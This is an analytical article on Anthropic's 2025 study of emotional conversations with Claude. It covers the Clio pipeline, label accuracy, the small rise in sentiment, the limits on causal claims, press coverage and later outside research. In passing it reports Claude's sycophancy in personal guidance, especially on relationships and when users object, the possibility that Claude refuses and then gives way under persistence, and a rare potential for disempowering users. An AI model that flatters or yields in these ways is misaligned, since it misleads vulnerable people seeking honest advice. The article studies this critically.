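# Anthropic's 2025 finding that users' expressed sentiment rises slightly during emotional conversations with Claude

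## The study and the conversations it covered

On 26 June 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that people who bring personal or emotional matters to its chatbot, Claude, tend to word their messages slightly more positively at the end of a conversation than at the start. The finding comes from *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship*, for which Miles McCain and fourteen colleagues at the company ran an automated analysis of about 4.5 million conversations.

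Claude is a general assistant that most people use for work and writing, and Anthropic did not design it for emotional support. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) describes the report as the company's first formal acknowledgment that people use it that way. The researchers call such chats affective conversations, which they define as personal exchanges with Claude driven by an emotional or psychological need, such as wanting relationship advice or company.

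The study was motivated by a concern about how seldom Claude pushes back, meaning that it resists or refuses something the user says or requests. It does so in fewer than one in ten supportive conversations. This lets people talk about sensitive things without fear of judgment, but it may also reinforce whatever view or mood they arrived with, which could be dangerous for someone in despair. A conversation that reinforces and deepens a user's low state is called a negative spiral. If negative spirals were common, users' wording should become more negative as conversations go on, and the researchers could look for that. They left two related risks for separate work, the reinforcement of delusions or conspiracy theories and extreme patterns of use.

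### How Clio works

The researchers ran the 4.5 million conversations through Clio, an in-house tool since renamed Anthropic Insights, rather than reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains in detail how the tool works.

A Clio run starts with a fixed list of questions. Some have set answers (does Claude push back, yes or no?) and some are open (what is the topic, in one sentence?). A Claude model reads each transcript and answers every question, under instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Clio then counts the set answers. For the open answers, a second model converts each one-sentence summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters, and a larger Claude model writes a title and a two-sentence description for each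 cluster from a sample of its members.

If someone asks Claude how to make peace with a sister after a quarrel over their mother's care, Clio might summarize the conversation as being about reconciling with a relative and put it in a cluster with many similar summaries. Clio drops any cluster with too few separate accounts or conversations. Finally, a model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Staff who work with the results see titles, descriptions and counts, though a small number of authorized employees can open individual records in a secure environment. In March 2026, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested these layered protections on a local copy of Clio with synthetic medical chats and found them insufficient.

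In their 2024 paper, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known subjects, and Clio sorted 94% of them correctly. That figure doesn't transfer to the 2025 study. Anthropic warned in its guidance for outside researchers, *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), that the published accuracy figures cover only questions about topic. The 2024 paper did not validate questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt. Pushback is a question about the model's behavior, and users' expressed sentiment is close to a question about their feelings, so both needed their own checks.

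### From 4.5 million conversations to 131,484

The team started with 4,459,238 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, between 6 and 18 April 2025. All came from Free and Pro accounts, and Claude.ai is open only to adults. The exact counts, prompts and definitions are in Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025).

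Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, sorted the conversations. It first excluded those whose main purpose was to produce content, such as a social media post, cover letter, translation or short story. The researchers added this filter after a pilot in which many apparent coaching and counseling conversations were actually requests for things like advertisements for a coaching business. Help with a personal letter to a friend did not count as content creation, even though it involves writing, so the filter mainly separated using Claude as a tool from talking with it about one's life.

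Haiku then assigned the remaining conversations to as many of six affective categories as applied, or to "other".

| Category | What the conversation has to involve |
|---|---|
| Interpersonal advice | Guidance on relationships, communication or social skills |
| Counseling | Assessment of, or help in coping with, troubled emotions, thinking or behavior, or personal problems at work, in a marriage or at a stage of life; there need be no illness |
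| Coaching | Personal growth and the development of one's strengths, with nothing to diagnose; sports coaching, business advice and technical help do not count |
| Companionship | A search for friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or a mutual emotional bond, with Claude or a character it plays |
| Romantic roleplay | Acted-out affection or love, such as dating or having a crush |
| Sexual roleplay | Acted-out scenes with detailed descriptions of sexual acts; a mention of kissing or a hug is not enough |

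Anthropic excluded conversations that fit only the "other" category. It also excluded roleplay with fewer than four messages from the human, because such short exchanges are usually requests for a story and involve little interaction. This left 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the original sample.

The boundaries between the categories are unclear. Clio put one cluster titled "navigate romantic relationship challenges" under companionship, and Anthropic concedes that it probably belongs under interpersonal advice. Someone with a difficult job may ask in one conversation how to handle a colleague, how to get promoted and whether their exhaustion is burnout, which combines advice, coaching and counseling. Anthropic reports that in every category except sexual roleplay, most conversations also carried the interpersonal advice label. The results for coaching, counseling and companionship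 therefore largely describe the same conversations under different headings, so agreement between them is weaker support than it looks.

The filters also seem to have let in some conversations they should have excluded. The definition of counseling given to Haiku rules out professional paperwork such as case summaries. Yet the researchers found two groups in the counseling conversations: people working through anxiety, chronic symptoms or stress at work, and people producing clinical documentation and assessment materials. Anthropic takes this as evidence that mental health professionals use Claude too, which is surely right. But many of those professionals' conversations should not have been in the sample under the study's own definition, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were.

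### How good the labels are

Three human raters checked the labels on conversations that users had chosen to share with Anthropic, for instance by submitting feedback or reporting a bug. Each rater first labeled the same 11 conversations alone, and the three then met to resolve their disagreements. They then independently labeled a total of 100 conversations. Their labels matched Claude's in 84.3% of cases on the type of affective conversation, 93.9% on whether it was content creation, and 89.8% on whether Claude pushed back. All three figures exceed the 80% threshold that the researchers had set in their pilots.

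The pushback figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Pushback is rare, so a classifier that always answered "no" would also agree with humans about nine times in ten, unless the shared conversations contained an unusual amount of it. The 2.9% figure has a different problem, because affective conversations are also rare. About 4.3 million conversations in the sample did not count as affective. If just 1% of that number had passed both filters by mistake, they would make up about 43,000 of the 131,484 that did count, or a third. Nothing suggests an error that large, and Anthropic expects only a small number of misclassified conversations. But agreement rates over 100 conversations, from users who are probably not typical, can't rule it out.

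The pilots used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, because WildChat leans toward casual and creative use. The right remedy is to test on real Claude conversations, and the 2025 team did this with its final prompts, though only on a small scale.

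To check what the sample might have missed, the researchers took 116,015 conversations that were not content creation and had Claude judge separately whether each was emotionally significant to the user. Of the significant ones, 86% also fell into at least one of the six categories. The rest often concerned medical information, dream interpretation or poetry analysis, which the team had deliberately left out as requests for information. The study therefore does not cover people who ask about a frightening diagnosis, though they may be as distressed as anyone in the sample.

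Anthropic also checked whether a handful of heavy users had generated the results, and concluded that they had not, because no category contained more than 1.15 conversations per user on average. It adds that people who talk to Claude all day may still exist. Frequent users may well be over-represented even with an average close to one. In a random sample, someone who held fifty conversations that fortnight was far more likely to appear than someone who held one, and if they appeared once, they would still count as one user with one conversation.

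### What else the study found

Most affective conversations were interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and both kinds of roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Romantic and sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1%, partly because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage it. The researchers excluded roleplay from the rest of the analysis, including the comparison of early and late messages, because there was so little of it. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had similarly found that emotional use was a small share of total ChatGPT use.

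People who came for companionship were often facing persistent loneliness, existential dread or trouble forming relationships. In longer conversations, coaching or counseling occasionally turned into companionship.

When Claude pushed back, it was mostly over safety. In coaching conversations, it usually did so when users asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. In counseling conversations, it usually did so when users talked about suicide or self-injury, or asked for professional therapy or a diagnosis, which Claude cannot provide. Claude therefore seems to have rarely pushed back when someone described a quarrel unfairly or a setback too bleakly.

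### The 2026 study of personal guidance

A pushback rate doesn't separate conversations where Claude had nothing to object to from those where it should have objected and didn't. A later Anthropic study by Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (30 April 2026), comes closer to addressing the original worry. It measured sycophancy, the tendency of an AI model to agree with or praise a person more than the facts warrant. The researchers sampled 1 million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In 37,657 of these, roughly 6%, people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives, such as whether to take a job or what to do about a partner.

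An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. In a typical case, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing one side of the story. Users also disputed Claude's assessment more often when asking about relationships (in 21% of conversations, against an average of 15% elsewhere), and Claude was sycophantic more often when users objected (18% of conversations) than when they did not (9%). Anthropic built training scenarios from these patterns. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, showed half the sycophancy of its predecessor on relationship guidance, although Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the drop was due to the new training data.

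These rates describe models from 2026, so they don't measure how often Claude agreed too readily in April 2025. They still show that the concern was reasonable and that it applies most to relationships, the main subject of interpersonal advice.

The 2025 and 2026 categories are too different for the rise from 2.9% to 6% to show that personal use of Claude doubled in a year. More than a quarter of the 2026 guidance conversations were about health and wellness, and another 11% were about personal finance. Many of these would not have counted in 2025, when the category left out requests for medical information and required an emotional or psychological need. The 2025 category did include conversations in which a lonely person chatted with Claude for company and never asked what to do, which the 2026 category left out. The 2025 figure is a share of conversations, while the 2026 figure is closer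 to a share of people because it was filtered for unique users. The two studies also used different models to sort the conversations.

The mix of conversations also depends somewhat on the day of the week. In its June report on the economic uses of Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from around 35% of chats on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. The thirteen days of the 2025 sample included three weekend days, slightly fewer than the usual proportion. Measuring a trend would require applying the 2025 questions to a 2026 sample drawn in the same way and sorted by the same model.

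## How the change in sentiment was measured and what was found

Anthropic scored the wording of users' messages, but not Claude's replies, near the start and near the end of each conversation, then subtracted the early score from the late one. A result above zero means the user's wording became more positive.

### The calculation

The comparison covers conversations about interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling and companionship with at least six user messages. The researchers added this minimum after their pilots to ensure they had enough text. Six is also the smallest number at which the first three messages and the last three do not overlap. Someone who asked one question about a breakup and left is counted in the 2.9% but not in this result. The result also excludes anyone who gave up in annoyance after four messages.

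Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had also sorted the conversations, gave the wording one of five labels. The researchers converted these into evenly spaced numbers: very negative (−1), negative (−0.5), neutral (0), positive (+0.5) and very positive (+1). The even spacing is a convenience, and it means that a move from very negative to negative counts as much as a move from neutral to positive, although the first probably matters more to the person writing.

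Suppose a man who has missed a promotion sends Claude six messages, and Haiku labels each one separately.

| Message | What he writes | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He is angry that a colleague got the job | Negative | −0.5 |
| 2 | He cries every night and feels worthless | Very negative | −1 |
| 3 | He asks whether to raise it with his manager | Neutral | 0 |
| 4 | He asks Claude to shorten the wording it suggested | Neutral | 0 |
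| 5 | He is frustrated that the meeting is two weeks away | Negative | −0.5 |
| 6 | He is relieved to have a plan | Positive | +0.5 |

His first three messages average −0.5 and his last three average 0. The sentiment change is 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5, which is one step on the five-label scale.

Anthropic does not state whether Haiku scored messages one at a time, as in this example, or read each group of three as a single text. The published prompt only has a slot for "content". If Haiku read the man's messages in groups, it might rate the first group very negative, because of the crying, and the last group positive, because of the relief. The change would then be +1.5, three times as large as when the same messages are scored one at a time.

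The choice also affects how often the measured change is exactly zero. One label per group allows only nine values, from −2 to +2 in steps of 0.5, while one label per message allows 25, in steps of one sixth. Labeling each message would therefore pick up small shifts in tone that group scoring would miss.

The calculation leaves out the middle of the conversation. If a user sends 50 messages, it uses only six. A user who sinks into despair halfway through and then recovers gets the same score as one whose mood never changed. Emotions do fluctuate in real support conversations. *Empath* (2026) traced emotions through Crisis Text Line conversations in which Black texters discussed grief with volunteers. The texters gradually became more hopeful, but their distress persisted, and the pattern varied between conversations.

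### What Haiku had to rate

The researchers instructed Haiku to rate only the sentiment a text expresses and ignore its subject. Haiku was to count joy, relief, freedom, peace, wonder and happiness as positive signs, and sadness, pain, suffering, crying, anger and frustration as negative ones. It was to label a text neutral if there was no clear sign of either.

Ignoring the subject makes sense because, if grief itself counted as negative, a widow's messages about her husband would score badly throughout, and no change in how she talked about him could register. The neutral rule is sensible too. In its 2026 guidance on this kind of analysis, Anthropic warned that a model forced to judge every conversation will do so even when the text gives it little to go on, and recommended offering an explicit way to decline, which "neutral" provides here.

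The neutral label covers people in very different states. It applies both to someone asking for a shorter draft and to someone who says flatly that they have stopped eating and no longer answer the phone. If the second person had been crying in their first few messages, the change to a flat tone would count as a rise in sentiment.

The prompt gives "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of text that Haiku should rate as positive. This is correct under the rules of the exercise, since the sentence expresses peace, but it means that the score cannot measure safety. If a user began a conversation in anguish about suicide and ended it calmly resolved to go through with it, the score would rise, possibly by a large amount. Nothing suggests that such conversations were common, but any that occurred would have raised the average.

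### How well Haiku rates sentiment

Anthropic tested the classifier on three public collections of text that already carried sentiment labels, using 1,000 examples from each.

| Test | Material | Possible answers | Haiku's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews | Positive, negative | 92.4% |
| SST-2 | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Positive, negative | 84.1% |
| TweetEval | Tweets | Positive, neutral, negative | 67.6% |

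The two higher figures come from easier tests, which have no neutral answer, so the researchers counted Haiku's neutral ratings as positive. The results for the affective conversations probably depend a lot on where Haiku draws the line between neutral and mildly positive or negative. Only the tweets test this, and Haiku disagreed with their existing labels about a third of the time. None of the tests checks whether Haiku can tell "negative" from "very negative", a difference of half a point on the scale.

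Anthropic describes 67.6% as approaching the best published result, 73.4%, but the two numbers are probably different measures. *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark and scores its sentiment task by macro-averaged recall. This is the average of three shares, which are the shares of positive, neutral and negative tweets that the model labels correctly. Accuracy is the share of all tweets that it labels correctly. Suppose that out of 100 tweets, 60 are neutral, 20 positive and 20 negative. A model that gets 48, 10 and 10 of them right has an accuracy of 68%, but its macro-averaged recall is the average of 80%, 50% and 50%, which is 60%.

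The figure of 73.4 matches the recall that *TimeLMs* (2022) gives for BERTweet, a model trained on 900 million tweets, so Haiku may be closer to the best result than it appears, or further from it. This uncertainty matters little, because tweets are hard to classify even for the best systems. Barbieri and colleagues note that short texts provide few contextual clues, and many chat messages are also short.

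The researchers also read the cases where Haiku and the existing labels differed. They concluded that most of these disagreements came from different definitions of sentiment, because the benchmarks largely record a writer's opinion of something while Haiku was rating the tone of the language. For example, a reviewer who calmly advises readers to skip a film has a negative opinion but a neutral tone. This reasonably explains the lower scores, but it also makes the higher scores weaker evidence that Haiku rates tone correctly, since the benchmarks mostly measure something else.

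The obvious check is to have people rate the tone of real messages to Claude and compare their ratings with Haiku's. Anthropic says it checked the sentiment labels manually and found them sensible, but it gives agreement rates only for the other labels it checked. In its 2026 account of opening the tool to outside researchers, Anthropic acknowledged that results are sensitive to how a question is worded and that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations. It removed one question from the results of a partner team at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

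Anthropic's main argument for trusting the scores despite their errors is that it uses them only for comparison. If Haiku rates everyone half a point too low, subtracting the early score from the late one removes the error. Random errors are less of a problem for the average than for single conversations. If Haiku labeled groups of three messages as accurately as it labels tweets, and its errors at the two ends were unrelated, it would get both ends right in only about 46% of conversations (0.676 × 0.676). Many individual rises and falls would then be wrong, but the errors could largely cancel out across thousands of conversations. They would not cancel out if Haiku erred in one direction at the end of conversations, for instance by labeling polite sign-offs as happy.

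### The result

The average sentiment change was slightly above zero in all four categories. Anthropic shows the averages in a chart but describes them in the text only with words such as "slightly", not figures. It also does not say how many of the 131,484 affective conversations had the six messages needed for the comparison.

The chart shows a 95% confidence interval for each average, which the researchers calculated with a method called the bootstrap. For a category with 10,000 conversations, for example, a computer draws a conversation at random, records its score and puts it back, repeating this until it has 10,000 scores. Some conversations are drawn several times and others never. The computer then averages the scores. The researchers repeated this whole process 1,000 times. In the usual version of the method, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the 1,000 averages.

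Such an interval shows how much the average might have varied if different conversations had been randomly sampled. It doesn't account for labeling errors, because every redrawn sample reuses the same labels. In a large sample, even a trivial change can be statistically distinct from zero. If the scores of those 10,000 conversations had a standard deviation of 0.4, the interval would extend only about 0.008 to either side of the average. The interval around an average of +0.02 would then be well above zero, yet a change of that size would be equivalent to one user in 25 moving up a single label while the rest stayed where they were.

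Anthropic also plotted how often each amount of change occurred, to check whether the average hid a split between people who improved a great deal and people who got much worse. It found no such split, and the plot has one peak, close to zero. No change was the most common outcome, but Anthropic calls this a plurality, so sentiment may have changed in more than half of the conversations. Rises outweighed falls, and large changes in either direction were uncommon.

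The typical user sounded much the same at the end of a conversation as at the start. The average change was positive because small rises moderately outnumbered small falls. In its key findings, Anthropic wrote that people express "increasing positivity over the course of conversations", which suggests a larger change. The researchers were more cautious with Axios, saying that the results were preliminary and that measures of expressed sentiment can be limited.

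### Whether the result rules out negative spirals

Anthropic states its conclusion more strongly in the key findings than later in the same post. In the key findings, it writes that the rise suggests Claude "doesn't reinforce or amplify negative patterns". Later, it writes that Claude "generally avoids" reinforcing them and that "the absence of clear negative spirals is reassuring".

If Claude's readiness to agree regularly made people feel much worse, the plot of sentiment changes should have a second peak or a thick tail on the negative side. It has neither. This is evidence against the fear that emotional conversations with Claude usually leave people feeling worse, though it only covers the sentiment expressed in their wording.

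The slight average rise does not show how many users ended up sounding worse. Suppose that 60% of conversations end on the same label as they began, 25% end one step higher and 15% end one step lower, with each step worth 0.5 points. The average change is 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 0.5 = +0.05. This hypothetical result fits the description of the real one, with a slightly positive average, a single peak at zero, more rises than falls and no dramatic swings. But in 10,000 such conversations, 1,500 users would end up sounding worse. The average would also be +0.05 if 90% stayed the same, 10% rose one step and none fell. Anthropic's plot shows some falls, which rules out the second case, but Anthropic does not give their share in the text.

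With other chatbots, sentiment rises for some users and falls for others. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) examined exchanges between users of the Chinese social network Weibo and Comment Robert, a chatbot that replies to their posts. Many users whose posts expressed sadness or frustration became more neutral or positive after its reply, while some who had started out positive became angry or frustrated. The study could show both changes because it grouped users by their initial sentiment. Its proportions don't apply to Claude, which is a very different product.

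A fall in the score is not necessarily a spiral. A person may begin politely and only later feel able to say how bad things are, which could be the most useful part of the conversation. The score can also miss a real spiral. Users whose first messages are already "very negative" are the ones the worry about spirals most concerns, but they start at −1, the lowest possible score, so the measure can register improvement but not deterioration.

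A table of how many conversations moved from each starting label to each of the five ending labels would help a good deal. It would show how often people who began in a neutral tone ended in a negative one, and how many who began at the most negative label stayed there. Since the table would contain only counts, Anthropic could probably publish it without exposing anyone's conversations.

Neither an average nor a plot of this kind would reveal rare harms. If one conversation in a thousand fell by the full two points, from very positive to very negative, the average would drop by just 0.002. Some serious harms seem to be about that rare. In a separate study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, Anthropic looked for the potential for severe disempowerment, meaning that an AI shapes someone's beliefs, values or actions so extensively that it fundamentally compromises their judgment. Anthropic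 found this potential in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the domain, and noted that even such a low rate affects a substantial number of people because so many use AI.

The measure would also have been poor at detecting the delusions and extreme use that the study set aside. A user whom Claude had encouraged to believe in a secret mission might well write with increasing joy, wonder and freedom, which the prompt lists as positive signs. Someone who talked to Claude every night might end each conversation in a slightly better mood but start each one in a worse mood than the one before. A comparison within single conversations would show only the improvements.

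## Whether Claude caused the change, and how outsiders judged the study

Users' wording became slightly more positive over the course of emotional conversations, but Claude may not have been the reason. Anthropic writes that it "cannot make causal claims about real-world emotional outcomes" because it analyzed only language and had no validated measure of how people felt. It adds in a footnote that people may sound negative in their early messages because they are describing a problem, then discuss it in more neutral language later.

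Anyone who concludes from the study that Claude makes people feel better is relying on four premises:

1. Users' wording became more positive between their first three messages and their last three.
2. The wording changed because the users felt better.
3. They would not have improved as much without Claude.
4. Conversations with fewer than six user messages, which Anthropic did not score, went about as well as the longer ones.

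The study supports the claim about wording reasonably well, given the limits of the classifier. The other premises are much weaker. Anthropic describes one problem with them in a footnote. The other problems discussed below are not in its report, but they are common objections to before-and-after comparisons and apply to this one.

### Whether people felt better

The pattern in the footnote could appear without any change in users' mood. A man might tell Claude that his wife left on Sunday and he can't stop crying, then ask twenty minutes later whether he should phone her sister. Haiku would probably rate the first message very negative and the question neutral, although he may be as unhappy as before. If one user in ten moved from negative to neutral for this reason and everyone else's rating stayed the same, the average would rise by 0.05. Anthropic describes the real rise only as slight,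 so an artifact of that size might account for all of it.

Politeness could have a similar effect. People often end a conversation with thanks or a goodbye, which falls within the last three messages. If Haiku scored each message separately, one warm sign-off rated positive instead of neutral would raise a user's late average by about 0.17. If three in ten users signed off this way, the overall average would rise by 0.05. Haiku's instructions don't list thanks as a positive sign, so it may have rated a bare "thanks" as neutral, but "thank you, that's such a relief" would clearly count as positive. Anthropic could check this by recalculating without each user's final message.

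Some of the rise may well reflect real relief, since people sometimes feel better after talking a problem through, and their wording would show it. But users may also sound more positive out of politeness, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Whether they would have felt better anyway

Even a real improvement in mood might have happened without Claude. Moods fluctuate, and people are more likely to seek support when their mood is unusually low. After an unusually low measurement, the next one tends to be closer to the person's average, a pattern called regression to the mean. Someone who writes to Claude right after an argument with her sister might have calmed down within an hour anyway.

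How much of the rise came from moods recovering by themselves depends partly on how long the conversations lasted, which Anthropic does not report. A mood has little time to recover in ten minutes, but plenty in a conversation that someone resumes over three days. Haiku sorted each conversation using the whole transcript, so the researchers did not select for unhappy openings, which would have made the effect larger. But users choose when to start a conversation, and they are more likely to start one on a bad evening than a good one.

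Users also choose when to stop. If they tend to keep writing until they feel better, their last three messages will be unusually positive, or unusually negative if they tend to leave when Claude annoys them. The six-message minimum makes this bias harder to judge because it excludes people who leave early. Suppose 60 out of 100 users stay long enough for Anthropic to score them, and their sentiment rises by 0.1 on average. If the other 40 left early because the conversation was going badly, and their sentiment fell by 0.15 on average, the average change across all 100 would be zero. Excluding short conversations could also understate the improvement, because some people leave after two messages with exactly the advice they wanted.

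A comparison group would help with most of these problems. The best version would randomly assign people to talk to Claude or to do something else, such as write in a diary. Anthropic could also have run an easier check on data it already had. Its sample included over four million conversations that were not affective, and the researchers could have scored the longer ones in the same way. If people asking for help with spreadsheets also ended up sounding slightly happier, the rise would probably have more to do with how chats usually go than with emotional support.

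The missing baseline also affects Anthropic's more modest conclusion that Claude generally avoids reinforcing negative emotional patterns, because that is a causal claim too. If sentiment in these conversations would normally rise by 0.1, because people state their problems first and say thank you last, then an observed rise of 0.05 would mean that Claude made users sound worse than they otherwise would have. Nothing suggests that this happened, but an average above zero can't rule it out. The rarity of large falls in sentiment is better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, since a small upward drift could not hide many of them.

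### Conversations with human helpers

Tone also improves when the helper is a person. *Empath*, a study of grief conversations on Crisis Text Line, used a language model to label each message with one of 37 emotions, then grouped the labels as positive, neutral or negative. Across 2,478 conversations with trained volunteers, 90.9% of texters began with a negative emotion. By the end, 70.9% expressed a positive one, while about a fifth still sounded negative.

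These figures look far more impressive than Claude's slight rise, but they don't show that volunteers help more. People who contact a crisis line usually start in a much worse state, so they have more room to improve. The researchers also skipped neutral and very short openings when they identified the starting emotion, which makes the beginnings look more negative. They took the final emotion from a single message. Gratitude was one of the positive labels, and many texters who began hopeless ended hopeful or grateful, so some of the apparent recovery may be people thanking a volunteer. The sample is also self-selected, because it includes only texters who filled in an optional survey afterwards. The researchers say they draw no conclusion about whether the counseling worked.

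In a side experiment in the same paper, the researchers had language models write imitation crisis conversations, including the texter's part. Average distress fell in these too, although no real texter was involved, presumably because the models had learned from human writing that such conversations end more hopefully than they begin. This shows that an improving tone can come from the conventions of a supportive conversation, though it doesn't mean that real texters' relief is an illusion.

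The volunteers' messages also show why improving tone is a poor target. On average, texters expressed slightly more distress right after a volunteer asked a question, and less after reassurance. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the questions failed, because questions often invite people to say more about what is wrong. A chatbot that only reassured people might likewise score better on Anthropic's measure than one that asked about what they were avoiding. This is a weakness in the measure, since the study began from a worry that Claude agrees too easily.

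### Press coverage

The first news reports differed in how much of this uncertainty they included. Axios, which had early access to the study, reported that the researchers could not claim lasting benefits, and that emotional dependency was hard to study because they had not followed individual users over time.

TechCrunch focused more on how rare companionship was. In *People use AI for companionship much less than we're led to think*, Iyer (2025) led with the 2.9% figure and contrasted it with the attention that AI relationships receive. The headline generalizes from Claude to all AI, which the study doesn't justify. Anthropic warns that products built for roleplay or companionship may show very different patterns. In the full article, which BusinessGhana republished, Iyer gives the sentiment result one sentence, writing that conversations become more positive "over time". A reader could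 easily take that to mean over weeks of use, but the study compared the beginning and end of a single conversation.

eWeek went furthest. Ticong (2025), in *Emotional AI?*, ran the rest of the headline as "Claude Makes Users Feel Better as They Chat" and wrote that people often leave feeling emotionally lighter. The study measured neither feelings nor what Claude caused. Ticong also suggested that Claude's low rate of pushback may have contributed to the improvement, but Anthropic published no comparison of sentiment in conversations with and without pushback, and it treats the low rate as a possible danger. The article does mention further down that the results concern expressed language and not lasting wellbeing.

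### Jared Moore's objections

The most detailed criticism came from Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher who had recently published a study of the dangers of using chatbots as therapists. That study did not test Claude. Moore told ZDNET that Anthropic's claims were reasonable but might not hold up under scrutiny (*Anthropic says Claude helps emotionally support users*, 27 June 2025).

Moore found the post "light on technical details". This criticism is fair to the post but much less so to the study, because Anthropic published an appendix with the sampling dates, full prompts, category definitions and accuracy-check results. Few companies' usage reports can be examined this closely. The appendix still lacks some basic numbers, including how many conversations the sentiment comparison covered.

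Moore's complaint that some yes-or-no questions were too broad is stronger. The classifier gave each conversation a single yes or no for pushback. Refusing to plan a starvation diet counts as a yes, and so does gently telling someone that one bad review doesn't make them a failure. Moore pointed out that therapists do the latter when they challenge delusional or intrusive thoughts, and that Anthropic's examples looked more like content filters. Anthropic's definition does include challenges to negative self-talk, so he was wrong if he meant that the question ignored them. But readers can't tell from a yes-or-no count how often those challenges occurred. The objection doesn't apply directly to the sentiment result, because Haiku chose from five labels there.

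Moore also wanted to know when pushback happened. He suggested that Claude might refuse at the start of a conversation and then give way as the user persisted. The appendix does not show whether this happened, because the classifier recorded only whether pushback occurred at some point. If it did, the sentiment score would show an improvement for a user who was angry when Claude refused to help with a dangerous diet and delighted when it finally agreed.

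He also suspected that the 2.9% figure left out use through the API, the interface that lets companies build their own products on Claude. The appendix confirms this, since the sample came only from Free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai. A therapy or companionship app built on Claude could give it quite different instructions and attract quite different users, and the study provides no evidence about how those users' conversations go.

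Moore's last objection was that it is hard to know whether the claims are true without independent access to the data, which an appendix could not provide.

### Outside access to the data

The same complaint was still being made a year later. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, published by MIT Technology Review on 18 August 2026, Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, said of AI companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a paper on the public WildChat collection, goes further. It says there is reason to doubt what the companies disclose and suggests that erotic conversations may be hidden inside broader categories. Anthropic's published method gives this some basis. Its filter removed non-interactive stories as content creation, so the figure of under 0.1% for romantic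 and sexual roleplay does not include written erotica.

Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public project that pools 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, all collected with users' consent. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) reports the project's finding that the filter Anthropic uses to study work would exclude 48% of these conversations. Health and relationships are prominent among the excluded topics. The filter is part of Anthropic's economic research, not the 2025 study, which looked for personal conversations. Anthropic replied that its reports address its research teams' specific questions and that independent research matters.

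The Observatory probably can't check the sentiment result. Its conversations average about three and a half user messages, and the comparison needs at least six. If 2.9% of its conversations were affective, it would have about 700, spread over 52 models, and excluding the short ones would reduce that number. Donated conversations may also leave out the most sensitive exchanges, because people hesitate to share them.

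Eight days after Guo's article, Anthropic described a different approach in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). In February, it had begun a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received categories and counts but did not see any conversations.

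Anthropic could review the groups' work only for user privacy, information that might help people misuse Claude, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups could otherwise publish what they liked, including results that were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic requested some corrections to their descriptions of the method. It also chose the groups, partly because it already knew and trusted them, and paid for the runs. It has since released the aggregate data from all three projects.

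This partly answers Moore and Reuel, because outsiders now set questions and interpret the answers. They still depend on Anthropic's sample, its tool and a Claude model's reading of each conversation. Anthropic's own staff can refine a question over several weeks, but the company judged that repeated privacy reviews would make this infeasible for outsiders. They had to test their questions on WildChat instead, which leaves more room for the wording errors that Anthropic admits are hard to catch. The risk is substantial, since *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which appears to be the Stanford group's paper, reports an initial accuracy of just 56% when the researchers compared Claude Haiku 4.5's labels with their own on small WildChat samples.

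Oxford's project comes closest to the subject of the 2025 study because it examines how people feel while using Claude and how those feelings relate to Claude's behavior. In its early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed.

The link between Claude's warmth and users' mood could arise in several ways. Claude's warmth may lift users' spirits, or cheerful users may draw warmer replies, since Claude adapts its tone to theirs. The subject may also affect both, as planning a birthday party makes for a friendlier exchange than disputing a tax bill. The measurement could contribute too, because a Claude model judged both the user's mood and Claude's behavior from the same transcript, and it might rate both highly when the conversation is generally pleasant.

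The case that warmth had an effect would be stronger if users became more positive after a warm reply, even when they had been gloomy just before it. An experiment that randomly gave some users a warmer version of Claude would be a stronger test.

The Oxford group also found that states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment relate to each other in Claude conversations much as they do when people browse the web. Some of what users experience with Claude may therefore not be specific to it, although this finding does not show whether their feelings improve. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's page still described the Oxford group's paper as unfinished.

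## Whether more positive wording means lasting wellbeing

Even if Claude caused the slight rise in expressed sentiment, users could sound more positive without being better off. Suppose a woman who has moved to a new city for work talks to Claude most evenings about how lonely she is. Researchers could ask about four outcomes in her case.

| Outcome | What it would mean for her | How researchers could measure it |
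|---|---|---|
| Expressed sentiment | Her last messages sound more cheerful than her first | Score the wording |
| Felt mood | She feels calmer when she closes the app | Ask her before and after |
| Wellbeing | Some weeks later she is less lonely and more satisfied with her life | Ask her validated questions several times over those weeks |
| Emotional dependency | She relies on Claude for comfort so heavily that it harms her, for instance because she stops calling her friends | Follow her use over time and ask how it affects her |

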